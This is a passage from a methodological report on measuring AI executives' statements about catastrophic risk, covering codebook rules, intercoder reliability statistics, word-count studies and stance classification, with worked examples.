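The field for the type of threat keeps a warning about terrorists from counting as a warning about the machines themselves.

Recording whose view a statement expresses prevents the serious error of attributing to speakers a view they reject. When Amodei explains doomerism, he says "we're doomed" only to disagree with it, but a keyword search would pick out those words as the most alarming in his answer.

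Coding seven fields takes longer than coding one and gives coders more chances to disagree. But separate fields record the conditions and the severity, which can't be recovered from a single "concerned" checkbox. An analyst can also combine the fields into one score later, and change how they are combined without recoding the statements.

### Coding the Davos answer twice

Two careful coders could fill in the table identically except for the status of the conditions. One might mark them as open because Amodei said "if". The other might mark them as already met because of an exchange a few minutes earlier. Amodei had said he wished for a longer timeline, and Beddoes told him that he could just slow down. He answered that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. By his own account, then, a race is under way. If that meets the condition,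 his sentence amounts to saying that there is risk now.

A weakness of that second interpretation is that the earlier exchange concerns racing, while Amodei also named building AI poorly and a lack of guardrails, neither of which he had described as a fact. He had also argued that the race could change if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. He said the remaining competition would then be between himself and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

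The codebook can settle the matter by having coders mark a condition as already met only if the speaker says so in the same answer. This rule adapts two of Volkens's instructions, to read the surrounding text and to infer nothing beyond what the speaker states. Under this rule, coders would mark the Davos conditions as open.

The same rule would separate two statements by Hassabis that sound alike. At Davos he said he was sure researchers would solve the technical problem if they had the time, focus and collaboration, and added, "It may be we don't have that", which leaves the condition open. In his July 2026 essay he wrote that people were not giving themselves that time, so a coder would record the dangerous condition as already met. A single scale of concern might hide this difference, although it could be the most important change in his position that year.

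The rule understates the worry of a speaker who sets out a condition in one answer and confirms it in another. To correct for this, coders can cross-reference such answers, as they would for Amodei's remark about adversaries. The analyst can then recalculate the results with those conditions counted as met and report whether any speaker's ranking changes.

Severity needs its own rule because Amodei begins the crucial passage with "this is a risk", and the coder has to work out what "this" means. In the full session, it refers to the malign AI in Beddoes's question. From that question, a coder can tell the kind of danger but not the scale of the harm. The World Economic Forum's podcast of the session opens with a montage that puts the same reply after a different question, about whether humanity will get through its technological adolescence "without destroying ourselves". Someone coding from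 the montage would record a threat to human survival. A coder should therefore take severity from a question only when the speaker's words refer back to it, and only after checking that the interviewer asked that question just before the reply.

### Words for probability

The likelihood field in the table has only three levels besides "not stated" because people don't agree on what probability words mean.

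*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, asked people to put numbers on words such as "likely". Members of the public gave figures for "likely" from below 10% to 100%. The 19 professional forecasters did not do much better. Ten of them took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and the lowest estimate was that eight slopes in 100 would avalanche. One explanation is that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to people who know how dangerous avalanches are.

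An AI executive might likewise reasonably use stronger words for a 15% chance of losing civilization than for a 15% chance of rain, because the outcome is so much worse. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies and 145 probability terms, analysed terms separately when researchers had told participants how severe the outcome was, because severity might change how people interpret the terms. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84%, but individual answers varied widely around both figures.

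Organizations have tried to standardize what these words mean. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales, which define "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and 60–90% at NATO. None of them defines "some chance", which Musk himself explained only as "above zero".

Printing one of these scales in the codebook would probably not help much. According to the European authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, giving people the IPCC's conversion table only slightly improved the match between their readings and the official ones. People also tended to put high probabilities too low and low ones too high, and some reversed the order of the terms. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested, with 924 people, ways of presenting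 numbers alongside the words, including putting the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Writers can use that format, but coders can't add numbers to what an executive has already said.

Even careful coders may keep disagreeing about hedged statements. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarizes several literature reviews, which found that each person interprets words like "likely" fairly consistently but that people differ from one another. For example, one person always takes "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another always takes it to mean at least 75%. Some studies question whether individuals are consistent, because the same person's reading can shift with the context. A study with a single coder could therefore produce consistent data that depend on how that one person interprets the hedges.

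For this reason coders should copy the speaker's exact phrase next to the level they choose, and should never turn words into percentages. The percentage field is only for numbers the speaker gave, such as the 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe that Amodei stated in 2023. Coders must also record the event each percentage refers to. At Davos, Beddoes reminded Hassabis that he had forecast a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. If the events weren't recorded, an analyst could mistakenly average that figure with Amodei's.

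### Pérez-Urbina's scheme

Pérez-Urbina has coded AI executives' texts in more detail than anyone else so far, but to measure a different quantity, the excessive trust in technology that Pérez-Urbina calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine (TSD). Twelve codes capture expressions of the doctrine, each with an opposite for sentences that contradict it, and ten more capture the ways an author responds to concerns about AI. Pérez-Urbina calculated how often each code appeared per 1,000 words of each text, then gave a weight of 2 to codes that seemed central or forceful and a weight of 1 to the rest.

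| Part of the score | Weight 2 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro: beliefs | Utopian future; near-magical power; technology drives progress; technology is always the answer; problems have a single definition; other approaches matter less | Focus on solutions; unquestioning implementation; technology is objective and superior; efficiency first; technical success equals social success; social issues framed as technical |
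| Pro: responses to concerns | Technical solution; dismissal; minimization | Acknowledging other people's criticism; justification; refutation; deflection; reframing |
| Anti: beliefs | Contradicting a belief of weight 2 | Contradicting a belief of weight 1 |
| Anti: responses to concerns | Non-technical solution | Acknowledging a risk |

Adding up the weighted rates gives a pro total and an anti total for each text, from which Pérez-Urbina calculates two measures:

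$$\text{adherence} = \text{pro} - \text{anti}$$

$$\text{balance} = \frac{\min(\text{pro}, \text{anti})}{\text{pro} + \text{anti}}$$

A balance of 0 means the text is entirely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

Mean adherence over the 14 texts was 13.37, with a standard deviation of 22.49, and mean balance was 0.24. Adherence scores ranged from about −23, for remarks Amodei prepared for a 2023 safety summit, to 55.15, for Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. An opinion piece Altman published two months earlier scored only 9.51. Pichai's score rose from −6.35 in 2020 to 28.83 in 2025. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, though two texts per author aren't enough to show that anyone changed their mind.

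The finding most relevant to catastrophic risk is that in 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in the doctrine's favour, often by proposing more technology. In the remaining text, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged no risks. Pérez-Urbina interprets the pattern as a tactic of validating readers' worries to make a technical fix seem natural.

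### Testing the scheme

The mean of 13.37 is not very informative with so much spread. If the 14 texts were independent random draws, the 95% margin on the mean would be about ±13, so the average text could be anywhere from neutral to strongly in favour of the doctrine. The texts also come in pairs from seven authors, so they are not independent. It is safer to emphasise the variety of positions, as Pérez-Urbina does, than to make any claim about the typical executive.

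Pérez-Urbina concedes that the weights are subjective, but argues that equal weights would be just as subjective and harder to defend in theory. That may be right, but the study reports no scores under other weights, so readers can't tell how much the choice affects its results. Changing the weights can reverse the sign of an essay's score. Suppose that for every 1,000 words an author describes a utopian future four times, proposes a technical fix twice, acknowledges a risk seven times and proposes a non-technical remedy once. With the study's weights, the pro total is 12, the anti total is 9 and adherence is +3. With equal weights, the totals are 6 and 8, and adherence is −2.

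Individual weights also look odd when the subject is catastrophic risk, because a technical solution gets the same weight as a dismissal. At Davos, Amodei acknowledged a risk, which would count 1 against the doctrine, and said that people could learn to control AI through science, which would count 2 in its favour. His warning would therefore score as net support for excessive trust in technology. That is defensible if the aim is to measure trust in technology, but the score is unsuitable for measuring concern about catastrophe.

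The code for who holds the concern affects the score even more. A sentence counts 1 against the doctrine if its author acknowledges a risk, but 1 in favour if the author acknowledges *other people's* criticism. "There are real dangers here" and "many see real dangers here" therefore move the score in opposite directions. Executives often write sentences that could be coded either way, so a codebook needs a written rule for them.

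Adherence also has the defect that Lowe and colleagues found in the manifesto score, because its denominator is the length of the whole text. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla's 2024 essay has an adherence of 32.38 and Pichai's 2025 text has 28.83, but Khosla's is higher only because a larger share of his essay received codes. Their balance scores are 0.26 and 0.18, which means that Khosla made about 2.8 weighted points in favour of the doctrine for every point against, and Pichai about 4.6. On a log-ratio, Pichai scores higher, by 1.52 to 1.05.

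The 13-of-14 result needs a comparison group, because following a risk with a remedy needn't be a tactic. Doctors who name a drug's side effects usually go on to say what to do about them. Coding texts by independent scientists or campaigners in the same way would show whether executives are unusual. The result also counts a text among the 13 if it follows a risk with a remedy just once, and a book chapter has dozens of chances to do so. A better measure would be the share of acknowledged risks that receive a technical fix, a political remedy, a dismissal or no response.

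Pérez-Urbina, the study's only author, reports neither a second coder nor any figure for agreement. He acknowledges that the analysis involved subjective interpretation and describes the paper as "a piece of anti-TSD discourse from a concerned techno-optimist". One reader with a declared position therefore made every decision about whether an executive was expressing their own concern or reporting someone else's. If a second person coded even three or four of the texts without seeing the first set of labels, readers could see how often those decisions depend on the coder.

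## Testing whether human coders agree

Researchers can check a coder by having a second person label the same statements and counting how often the two match. The percentage of matches is hard to interpret because two people who guessed would also match some of the time. In *Tutorial 6*, an online exercise in content analysis, two people coded 50 posts on two variables, one with two possible labels and one with four, and matched on 84% of the posts for each. The exercise's reliability figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement on the two-label variable and 25% on the four-label one, so 84% agreement is much less impressive on the two-label variable.

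Intercoder reliability is how much independent coders agree when labeling the same texts, beyond the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

### Kappa and alpha by hand

Cohen's kappa compares the coders' agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c a_c b_c$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of statements that both coders label the same way, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the shares of statements that coders A and B put in category *c*. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the level expected by chance, and negative when it is below that level.

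Suppose two coders label 20 statements as unconcerned (0), concerned on a condition (1) or concerned outright (2). All the numbers are invented.

| | B gives 0 | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| A gives 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| A gives 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B's total | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

The coders agree on 15 of the 20 statements, so $p_o$ is 0.75. Chance agreement is (6×6 + 8×7 + 6×7)/400, or 0.335. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.335)/(1 − 0.335) = 0.62.

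Kappa in this form handles only two coders and counts every mismatch as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, tolerates missing labels and can treat a near miss as less serious than a wide one. Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, describe a growing consensus on it among communication researchers. The formula is

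$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared distance between two labels for the same statement, and $D_e$ is the average squared distance between any two labels in the whole pool.

The nominal version sets the distance between any two different labels at 1. In the example, $D_o$ is 5/20 = 0.25. The pool holds 40 labels (12 zeros, 15 ones and 13 twos), which make 780 possible pairs. The two labels differ in 531 of these pairs (12×15 + 12×13 + 15×13), so $D_e$ is 0.68 and alpha is 0.63.

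The interval version uses the numerical gap between labels, so a 0 against a 2 has a squared distance of 4. All five mismatches in the example are one step apart, which leaves $D_o$ at 0.25. But $D_e$ rises to (180 + 195 + 4×156)/780 = 1.28, and alpha rises to 0.80. The ordinal version measures the distance between two categories by how many labels the coders put in and between them:

$$\delta_{ck} = \frac{n_c}{2} + (\text{labels between } c \text{ and } k) + \frac{n_k}{2}$$

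It also gives 0.80 here, because the coders used the three categories about equally often.

Nominal alpha suits fields whose categories have no natural order, such as the type of threat or whose view a statement expresses. Ordinal alpha suits severity and likelihood expressed in words. Interval alpha suits a score that the analyst will average, since averaging assumes that the steps are equal. "Not stated" isn't a point on an ordinal or interval scale, so agreement on whether a statement gives a likelihood needs a separate nominal test.

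For the same labels, nominal alpha was 0.63 and interval alpha was 0.80, so a researcher should choose between them before seeing the results. A change in the labels can also raise one and lower the other. If the coders had matched on 16 statements and kept the same totals, but one of the four mismatches had been a 0 against a 2, nominal alpha would have risen to 0.71 and interval alpha would have fallen to 0.73.

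### When a category is rare

Now suppose the 20 statements come from a product launch, where executives seldom mention danger. Both coders give 18 of them a 0. Coder A gives the nineteenth a 1 and the twentieth a 0, and coder B does the reverse. They agree on 90% of the statements, but not on which one contains a conditional warning. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05.

Some statisticians consider this drop a flaw in kappa and prefer coefficients that stay high when one category dominates. One such coefficient, Gwet's AC1, would be about 0.9 here. The low kappa is more informative for a study of risk statements, which aims to find statements like the two that the coders disputed. The higher figure might be reasonable if the aim were to describe the whole launch.

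It is also very unstable. If coder B changed the label on the nineteenth statement to a 1, kappa would jump from −0.05 to 0.64. Even in the earlier example, where all three categories were common, the rough 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n(1-p_e)^2}} = \pm 0.29$$

which would shrink to ±0.09 with 200 statements. For a rare category, the number that matters is how many examples of it the test contains. If one statement in 20 is a conditional warning, a random test needs about 600 statements to include 30. A researcher can get there faster by searching for statements with "if" and "unless" in them, but should report that sample's coefficient separately, because kappa and alpha both depend on how common each category is.

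Calculating agreement separately for each category avoids some of this confusion. The figure is twice the number of statements that both coders put in the category, divided by the total number of times the two coders used that category. In the product launch, it is 36/38 = 0.95 for "unconcerned" and 0/2 = 0 for "concerned on a condition".

### What manifesto researchers found

The Manifesto Project has relied on a single expert to code each party programme. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) tested its 56-category scheme by having several experts apply it to the same documents. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) report in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* that agreement was low, and that major causes were the scheme's complexity and the unclear boundaries between many of its categories.

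Laver, Mikhaylov and Benoit also helped write the 2016 paper, which promotes a rival method. The project's own staff are more positive. Merz, Regel and Lewandowski (2016) write in *The Manifesto Corpus* that the extensive feedback coders get from a supervisor during training has proved essential for acceptable reliability. The project also publishes coder reliability scores with its data. But a training test can only show whether a coder has learned the scheme, not how far two coders would agree on a new programme that only one of them will read.

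Benoit and colleagues replaced the 56 categories with a short series of questions. Coders decided whether a sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither, and if it was about one of them, they placed it on a five-point scale. Experts and untrained online workers coded 18,263 sentences from British manifestos this way, and the averages from the two groups gave very similar party positions. Benoit and colleagues warn that averaging across more coders removes errors that differ from one coder to the next, but not a bias that all the coders share.

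For AI risk, the equivalent first question is whether a statement concerns catastrophe at all. Likelihood, severity and conditions come afterwards.

Small error rates distort rare categories the most. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 statements are outright warnings. Coders catch 80% of them, or 32, and wrongly label 5% of the other 960, or 48, as warnings. They report 80 warnings, twice the true number, and 60% of those are wrong. Most of the warnings attributed to an executive who rarely warns about AI could therefore be coding mistakes. The easiest safeguard is to have someone check every statement that receives a rare label, along with a random sample of the rest.

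### Coding a statement with a famous name on it

The speaker's identity may also influence coders. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the original party names, then randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the conservative People's Party, the radical-right Freedom Party or no party. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" while another read the same sentence attributed to the Freedom Party. Coders marked each statement's position on immigration as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear.

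Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated the experiment on language models in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. They found that including the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points over the version with no name, and lowered the probability of "neutral" by 19 points and "negative" by 3. The Freedom Party's name made labels more negative, while the two mainstream parties' names had no detectable effect.

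Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders fall back on the party's reputation when a statement is ambiguous. This is plausible for sentences such as "Immigration will be clearly regulated", which could be read as a welcome or a warning. But the direct evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main effect, because in the regressions in their online appendix, none of the terms that would show a stronger effect on ambiguous statements differs reliably from zero.

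The same thing could easily happen with AI executives. Amodei has a reputation for worrying and Altman for having retreated from earlier warnings, so a coder might mark "there is some risk here" as concern when Amodei says it and as a formality when Altman does. The results would then reflect the reputations coders already had in mind. A shift as large as the Greens' would raise a speaker's average by 0.25 on a scale from −1 to +1, even if the wording were identical.

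Kappa and alpha would not detect a bias that coders share. Coders who have the same opinion of Amodei will interpret his vague sentences the same way, which may even raise their agreement.

One solution is masking, which means removing names and other clues to a speaker's identity before coding. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also removed the sentences around each statement, but the codebook for AI risk requires coders to read them. Those sentences may hint at who is speaking, for example by mentioning Claude or a dispute with the Pentagon. After coding a masked passage, coders can write down who they think is speaking. The analyst can then check whether the scores differ when coders guess correctly.

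A researcher could instead repeat the Austrian experiment on a few AI statements, with Altman's name, Amodei's name or no name. But two coders labelling 60 statements would supply only about 40 labels for each condition, compared with 400 in Austria. Standard errors would be roughly three times as large, so the test probably couldn't reliably detect even an effect as large as the one for the Greens. Masking names by default is safer than running a small test and concluding that names don't matter.

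### Mistakes and real ambiguity

Some disagreements occur because coders are tired or careless, and others because a statement can be read in more than one way. Baden and colleagues call the second kind "valid disagreement" and argue that researchers shouldn't count it as error. One of their examples is a prediction by the columnist Paul Krugman that it would be "almost impossible" for Donald Trump to win re-election "legitimately". A coder recording the outcome and its probability could defend at least five answers. Krugman could have meant, for instance, that Trump would lose or that he might win by cheating.

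Public figures sometimes leave their meaning open on purpose so that different audiences can each hear what they prefer. An AI executive speaking to both investors and regulators has an obvious reason to do this. When a statement is deliberately ambiguous, forcing coders to agree on one meaning hides the ambiguity. Coding only explicit claims is no better, because it leaves out the hedged ones.

To tell whether coders disagreed because one made a mistake or because the statement is ambiguous, researchers can give the statement to new coders. If four out of five choose the same label, the original disagreement was probably a mistake. If they split again, the statement probably supports both readings. A coder who disagrees with everybody across many statements needs retraining.

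Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, use a similar test. They bring in two people who had no part in creating the reference labels, and separate errors of one step on the scale from larger ones. One-step errors tend to mean that neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart, while larger ones suggest that somebody misunderstood the concept. They treat the pair's errors as a measure of how ambiguous the task is. They acknowledge that carelessness could distort this measure, so they chose coders with relevant expertise, kept the sample small and set no time limit.

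When coders repeatedly disagree in the same way, the codebook usually needs a new rule. Altman's remark that "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" would divide coders whose only options are "rules it out", "possible" and "more likely than not". His sentence is fairly clear, but the codebook has no label for "unlikely". Adding one would remove the disagreement, and the researcher must then recode the earlier statements under the new rule.

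Isolated mistakes call for adjudication, in which a third person reviews the case and decides. Most teams adjudicate only the mismatches, but two coders can agree and both be wrong. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose reviewing a random share of the agreed cases too, with every case having a known chance of review. They designed the method to correct a classifier's labels, and its treatment of the human labels is also useful without a classifier. For each statement, the corrected value is

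$$\hat{M} = \hat{\mu} + \frac{V}{\rho}(A - \hat{\mu})$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the adjudicator's predicted label given what the coders chose, *A* is the adjudicator's actual label, *V* is 1 if the adjudicator reviewed the case and 0 otherwise, and *ρ* is the chance of review.

In an invented example, two coders label 400 statements. They agree that 100 are warnings and 220 are not, and they disagree on 80. An adjudicator reviews 40 of the disputed statements and labels 24 of them as warnings, which implies 48 among all 80. The adjudicator also reviews a tenth of the agreed statements, confirming all ten sampled warnings but finding two warnings among the 22 sampled statements that both coders had labeled as non-warnings, which implies about 20 among all 220. The estimated total is 100 + 48 + 20 = 168 warnings, or 42% of the statements. Reviewing only the disagreements would have given an estimate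 of 37%.

In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, Chew and Williams' method had 10–17% less error than using the adjudicated labels alone, provided the coders' own labels carried useful information. But the method defines the correct label as whatever the adjudicator would choose, so it can't resolve ambiguity in the statements themselves.

When coders keep disagreeing about a statement, the best record is the distribution of their labels. If three of five coders give Nadella's "runaway AI, if it happens, it's a real problem" a +1 and two give it a 0, the analyst can store all five labels and use their average, 0.6. A single +1 from an adjudicator would look more certain than the evidence allows. The analyst can also rerun the analysis using the most worried reading of every disputed statement, then the least worried. If the ranking of speakers changes, readers should know that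 it depends on how coders interpreted hedged statements.

### Running the test

Coders should train on statements that won't appear in the study. Volkens's manifesto handbook includes a reliability test for this purpose. The coders then pilot the codebook on statements from every speaker and type of venue, including plenty of hedged ones. They label the statements separately, compare answers and help revise the codebook, usually more than once. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) found that repeated revision raised kappa by 0.1 to 0.5 across six tasks, compared with instructions written in one go. They measured agreement between language models and people, so the gain for pairs of human coders may be smaller. They also found that experts agreed with each other more than online workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4. Experts on AI risk may agree partly because they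 share opinions about the speakers, which is another reason to mask names.

The real test requires new statements and coders who work independently. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, warns that coders who settle their doubts by consensus produce deceptively high agreement, which no longer indicates whether another team could replicate the data. Coders should therefore discuss their labels only after both sets are final, and the published coefficient should be calculated from those labels. Two people can usually code all of a few hundred statements from a handful of executives, and additional coders can label the statements on which they disagree.

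The results should include a coefficient with its margin of error for every field, the agreement for every category and the table of mismatches. A single average could hide that coders agreed almost perfectly on the type of threat but hardly at all on whether a condition was open. The results should also show agreement for each speaker, since a speaker who hedges more will probably have noisier scores.

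Baden and colleagues list several customary thresholds for agreement coefficients. Krippendorff's strict standard is an alpha above 0.8, many researchers accept 0.67, and values just above 0.4 meet an older, more lenient guideline. These are conventions, and the right level depends on the use. A large study can tolerate noisier labels if the errors are mostly random, while a small one looking for subtle differences needs high agreement. Studies of AI executives are small, and a change in one speaker's position may be subtle, so a strict standard makes sense for fields used in comparisons over time.

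A fixed threshold also gives researchers an incentive to make the coding easier. They can drop a difficult field, tell coders to label every hedged sentence "unclear", or replace stance with a cruder measure. Each change raises alpha but makes the data less useful. A field with an alpha of 0.6 may be worth keeping if new coders disagree on the same statements, as long as the researcher publishes the conflicting labels and doesn't base a ranking on small differences.

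A high alpha doesn't show that a measure is valid, meaning that it captures what the researcher wants to measure. If coders followed a rule to mark every statement containing "extinct" or "extinction" as a warning, they would agree almost perfectly. But they would also wrongly mark Altman's remark that he doesn't think "we're all going to go extinct" as a warning. A computer program applying that rule would be perfectly consistent and make the same mistake.

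## Counting risk words and classifying sentiment or stance

The simplest way to code statements is to make a list of words that signal risk, called a dictionary, then count how often each speaker uses them and divide by the number of words in the text. A speaker who uses listed words 15 times in a text of 3,000 words has a rate of 5 per 1,000. A computer can calculate these rates in seconds, and anyone with the same list and texts will get the same result.

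### The Financial Times count

The Financial Times used this method for its June 2026 comparison, which found about 5 matching words per 1,000 from Anthropic and Amodei against 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, describes the texts on Anthropic's side as official statements, social media posts and contributed articles from that year. It also gives the counts for three of the words:

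| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "risk" | 336 | 30 | 11.2 |
| "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 | 12.8 |
| "safeguard" | 121 | 33 | 3.7 |
| All three | 585 | 73 | 8.0 |

If these were the only words on the list, the published rates would imply about 117,000 words of text from Anthropic and 122,000 from OpenAI. A longer list would imply more text. With so much text, chance can't explain an eightfold gap, but the choice of words and documents might explain some of it.

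"Vulnerability" is a doubtful choice of risk word. In the same months, Anthropic was presenting Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, and announcements of such a product will often use the word, whatever the company thinks about catastrophe. Removing it only lowers the ratio from 8.0 to 7.3, so the result doesn't depend on it. "Safety" would be a bigger problem if it is on the list, because companies use it in reassurances as well as warnings. Digital Today describes the list as covering risk, regulation and safety, but Ars Technica describes it as covering risk, regulation or restrictions.

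The type of document can matter even more. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company's registration statement for its share offering has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures. Suppose, with invented figures, that each page has 500 words and "risk" appears 10 times per 1,000 words. Those pages alone would contain the word 450 times, more than the 336 in the Financial Times count. Companies have to warn investors about risks when they sell shares, so those 450 mentions would mostly reflect securities law.

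The count is good evidence that Anthropic and Amodei wrote about risk much more than OpenAI and Altman did in early 2026. It doesn't show how likely or how severe either side thinks a catastrophe would be, or whether anyone is sincere. Two invented passages show how little the count reveals about stance:

> "The risk of losing control is real. It is a risk to everyone alive, and no safeguard we have today would stop it."

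> "The risk of losing control is imaginary. It is a risk in films, and we need no safeguard against a screenwriter's bad dream."

Each passage has 23 words and uses "risk" twice and "safeguard" once, so both score 130 per 1,000.

A dictionary also misses statements that use other words. Altman's "lights out for all of us" contains none of the three words in the table. Digital Today reports that he joked on a podcast in April 2026 that announcing you have built a bomb and will drop it on people is a surprising way to market a product. He was clearly taking a position on Anthropic's warnings, but the joke contains none of the three words either. A count of written statements would leave it out anyway because he said it aloud.

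A researcher who uses a dictionary should fix its word list before counting and publish the count for every word. Someone should also read a random sample of the matches to see how many concern catastrophe, and a sample of the passages without matches to see what the list missed.

### Why tone is a poor guide

Sentiment scoring also starts from a dictionary, but each word has a value, such as +1 for "wonderful" and −1 for "terrible". The simplest version adds up the values and divides by the number of words. More advanced versions train a model on texts that people have labelled as positive or negative.

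The method fails for AI risk because executives often describe grave dangers calmly. Suppose a dictionary scores "powerful" and "safety" as +1 each and "threat" as −1. In June 2026, Amodei compared future AI systems to nuclear materials in a sentence that, as the Washington Examiner quotes it, uses "threat" twice and "powerful" and "safety" once each. This grave warning would score zero and be classified as neutral.

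Dismissals can be misclassified in the other direction. Nadella's remark that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up contains "worried", which a simple dictionary would score as negative. Software that handles negation might correctly classify the remark as relaxed, but it would also classify "I'm thrilled that people finally see how dangerous this is" as cheerful, even though it is a warning. A more accurate sentiment model would not fix this, because it would still measure tone rather than the speaker's view of the risk.

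### Classifying stance

Researchers have tested stance classification on hedged expert speech most thoroughly with central bankers' statements. Central bankers know that investors will examine every word, and Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), joked about "learning to mumble with great incoherence". Analysts call a statement hawkish if it favours higher interest rates to control inflation, and dovish if it favours lower rates to support jobs and growth. Tone is an unreliable guide to stance here too. *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence* (Yao, Chai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a "strong" labour market can be a dovish signal in a weak economy and a hawkish signal in an overheated one.

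To classify stance, a researcher first writes a proposition. *Op-Fed* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025) used "We should tighten monetary policy", and its coders decided whether each sentence from a Fed meeting implied it, contradicted it or did neither. For AI risk, small changes in the proposition's wording matter. Musk's "some chance – above zero" of AI killing everyone supports "AI might kill everyone" but doesn't commit him to "AI will probably kill everyone". Testing each statement against both propositions separates hedged warnings from stronger ones. The researcher also needs separate propositions about policies, because an executive can agree that AI is dangerous but oppose a policy meant to reduce the danger.

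The coder then chooses "supports", "opposes", "neither" or "unclear". "Neither" is for statements that take no side, and "unclear" is for those that seem to take a side the coder can't identify. Combining the two would make a speaker who is evasive about extinction look like one who is talking about something else. *Op-Fed* has an "ambiguous" label for the same reason. *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026), a study of Brazil's central bank, also usefully separates neutral sentences about the economy from "out-of-context" ones, such as names and administrative details.

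*From Tone to Trajectory* (2026) scores central bankers' sentences for uncertain language separately from policy stance, so a sentence can be both hawkish and tentative. Coders of AI statements could also record hedges separately from stance, using the likelihood and conditions fields in the codebook.

Coders and classifiers also need the surrounding conversation. Kanganis and Keith describe a Fed official who said "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal". A reader has to go back 19 sentences to learn that the proposal was a quarter-point rise in interest rates. In their first random sample, 65% of the sentences needed some context before a coder could label the stance. That estimate is rough, because only 27 of the 200 sentences expressed an opinion on monetary policy and so reached that stage. But interviews with AI executives are full of similar replies, and a classifier can't reliably label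 the stance of "Yes, absolutely" without the question.

Once the labels and context are settled, the researcher either trains a model on statements that people have already labelled or gives a large language model written instructions. *Stay Tuned*, a paper in *Political Analysis*, found that elaborate prompts improved results but that training worked better. It also found that a model trained on one subject can sometimes classify texts about another. This could help with AI executives, whose statements are too few to supply hundreds of training examples and still leave enough for a test. For instance, a researcher could train a model on the public debate about AI regulation and use it to classify executives' statements about extinction, but would need to test whether this works.

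Prompting is easier, and the Brazilian study shows how to make the results easier to check. Following its prompt, the model copies out the phrases that support a hawkish or dovish reading and weights each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula calculates the score from these weights, and a person can check whether the copied phrases justify the label. To help the model calibrate, the prompt also states that March 2020 was strongly dovish and May 2021 was hawkish. An equivalent prompt for AI risk would state that Amodei is worried and Zuckerberg isn't, which would build their reputations into the scores, so invented example sentences would be safer.

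### Reporting errors by class

A single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. The invented results below compare the labels that people and a classifier gave the same 200 statements, with the "unclear" label omitted for simplicity.

| People's label | Classifier: supports | Classifier: opposes | Classifier: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 30 | 2 | 18 | 50 |
| Opposes | 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 |
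| Neither | 8 | 4 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 44 | 18 | 138 | 200 |

The classifier is right 150 times, so its accuracy is 75%. But a program that always answered "neither" would get 60%. For each label, *precision* is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the statements deserving the label that receive it. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

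For "opposes", precision is 12/18 = 0.67, recall is 12/30 = 0.40 and F1 is 0.50. F1 is 0.64 for "supports" and 0.84 for "neither". The average F1, weighted by the number of statements in each category, is a respectable 0.74, but it mostly reflects the easiest category, "neither".

These errors would make the executives as a group look more worried than they are, because the classifier missed most of the dismissals. People found 50 statements supporting the proposition and 30 opposing it, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. The classifier found 44 and 18, a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

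### How accurate the classifiers have been

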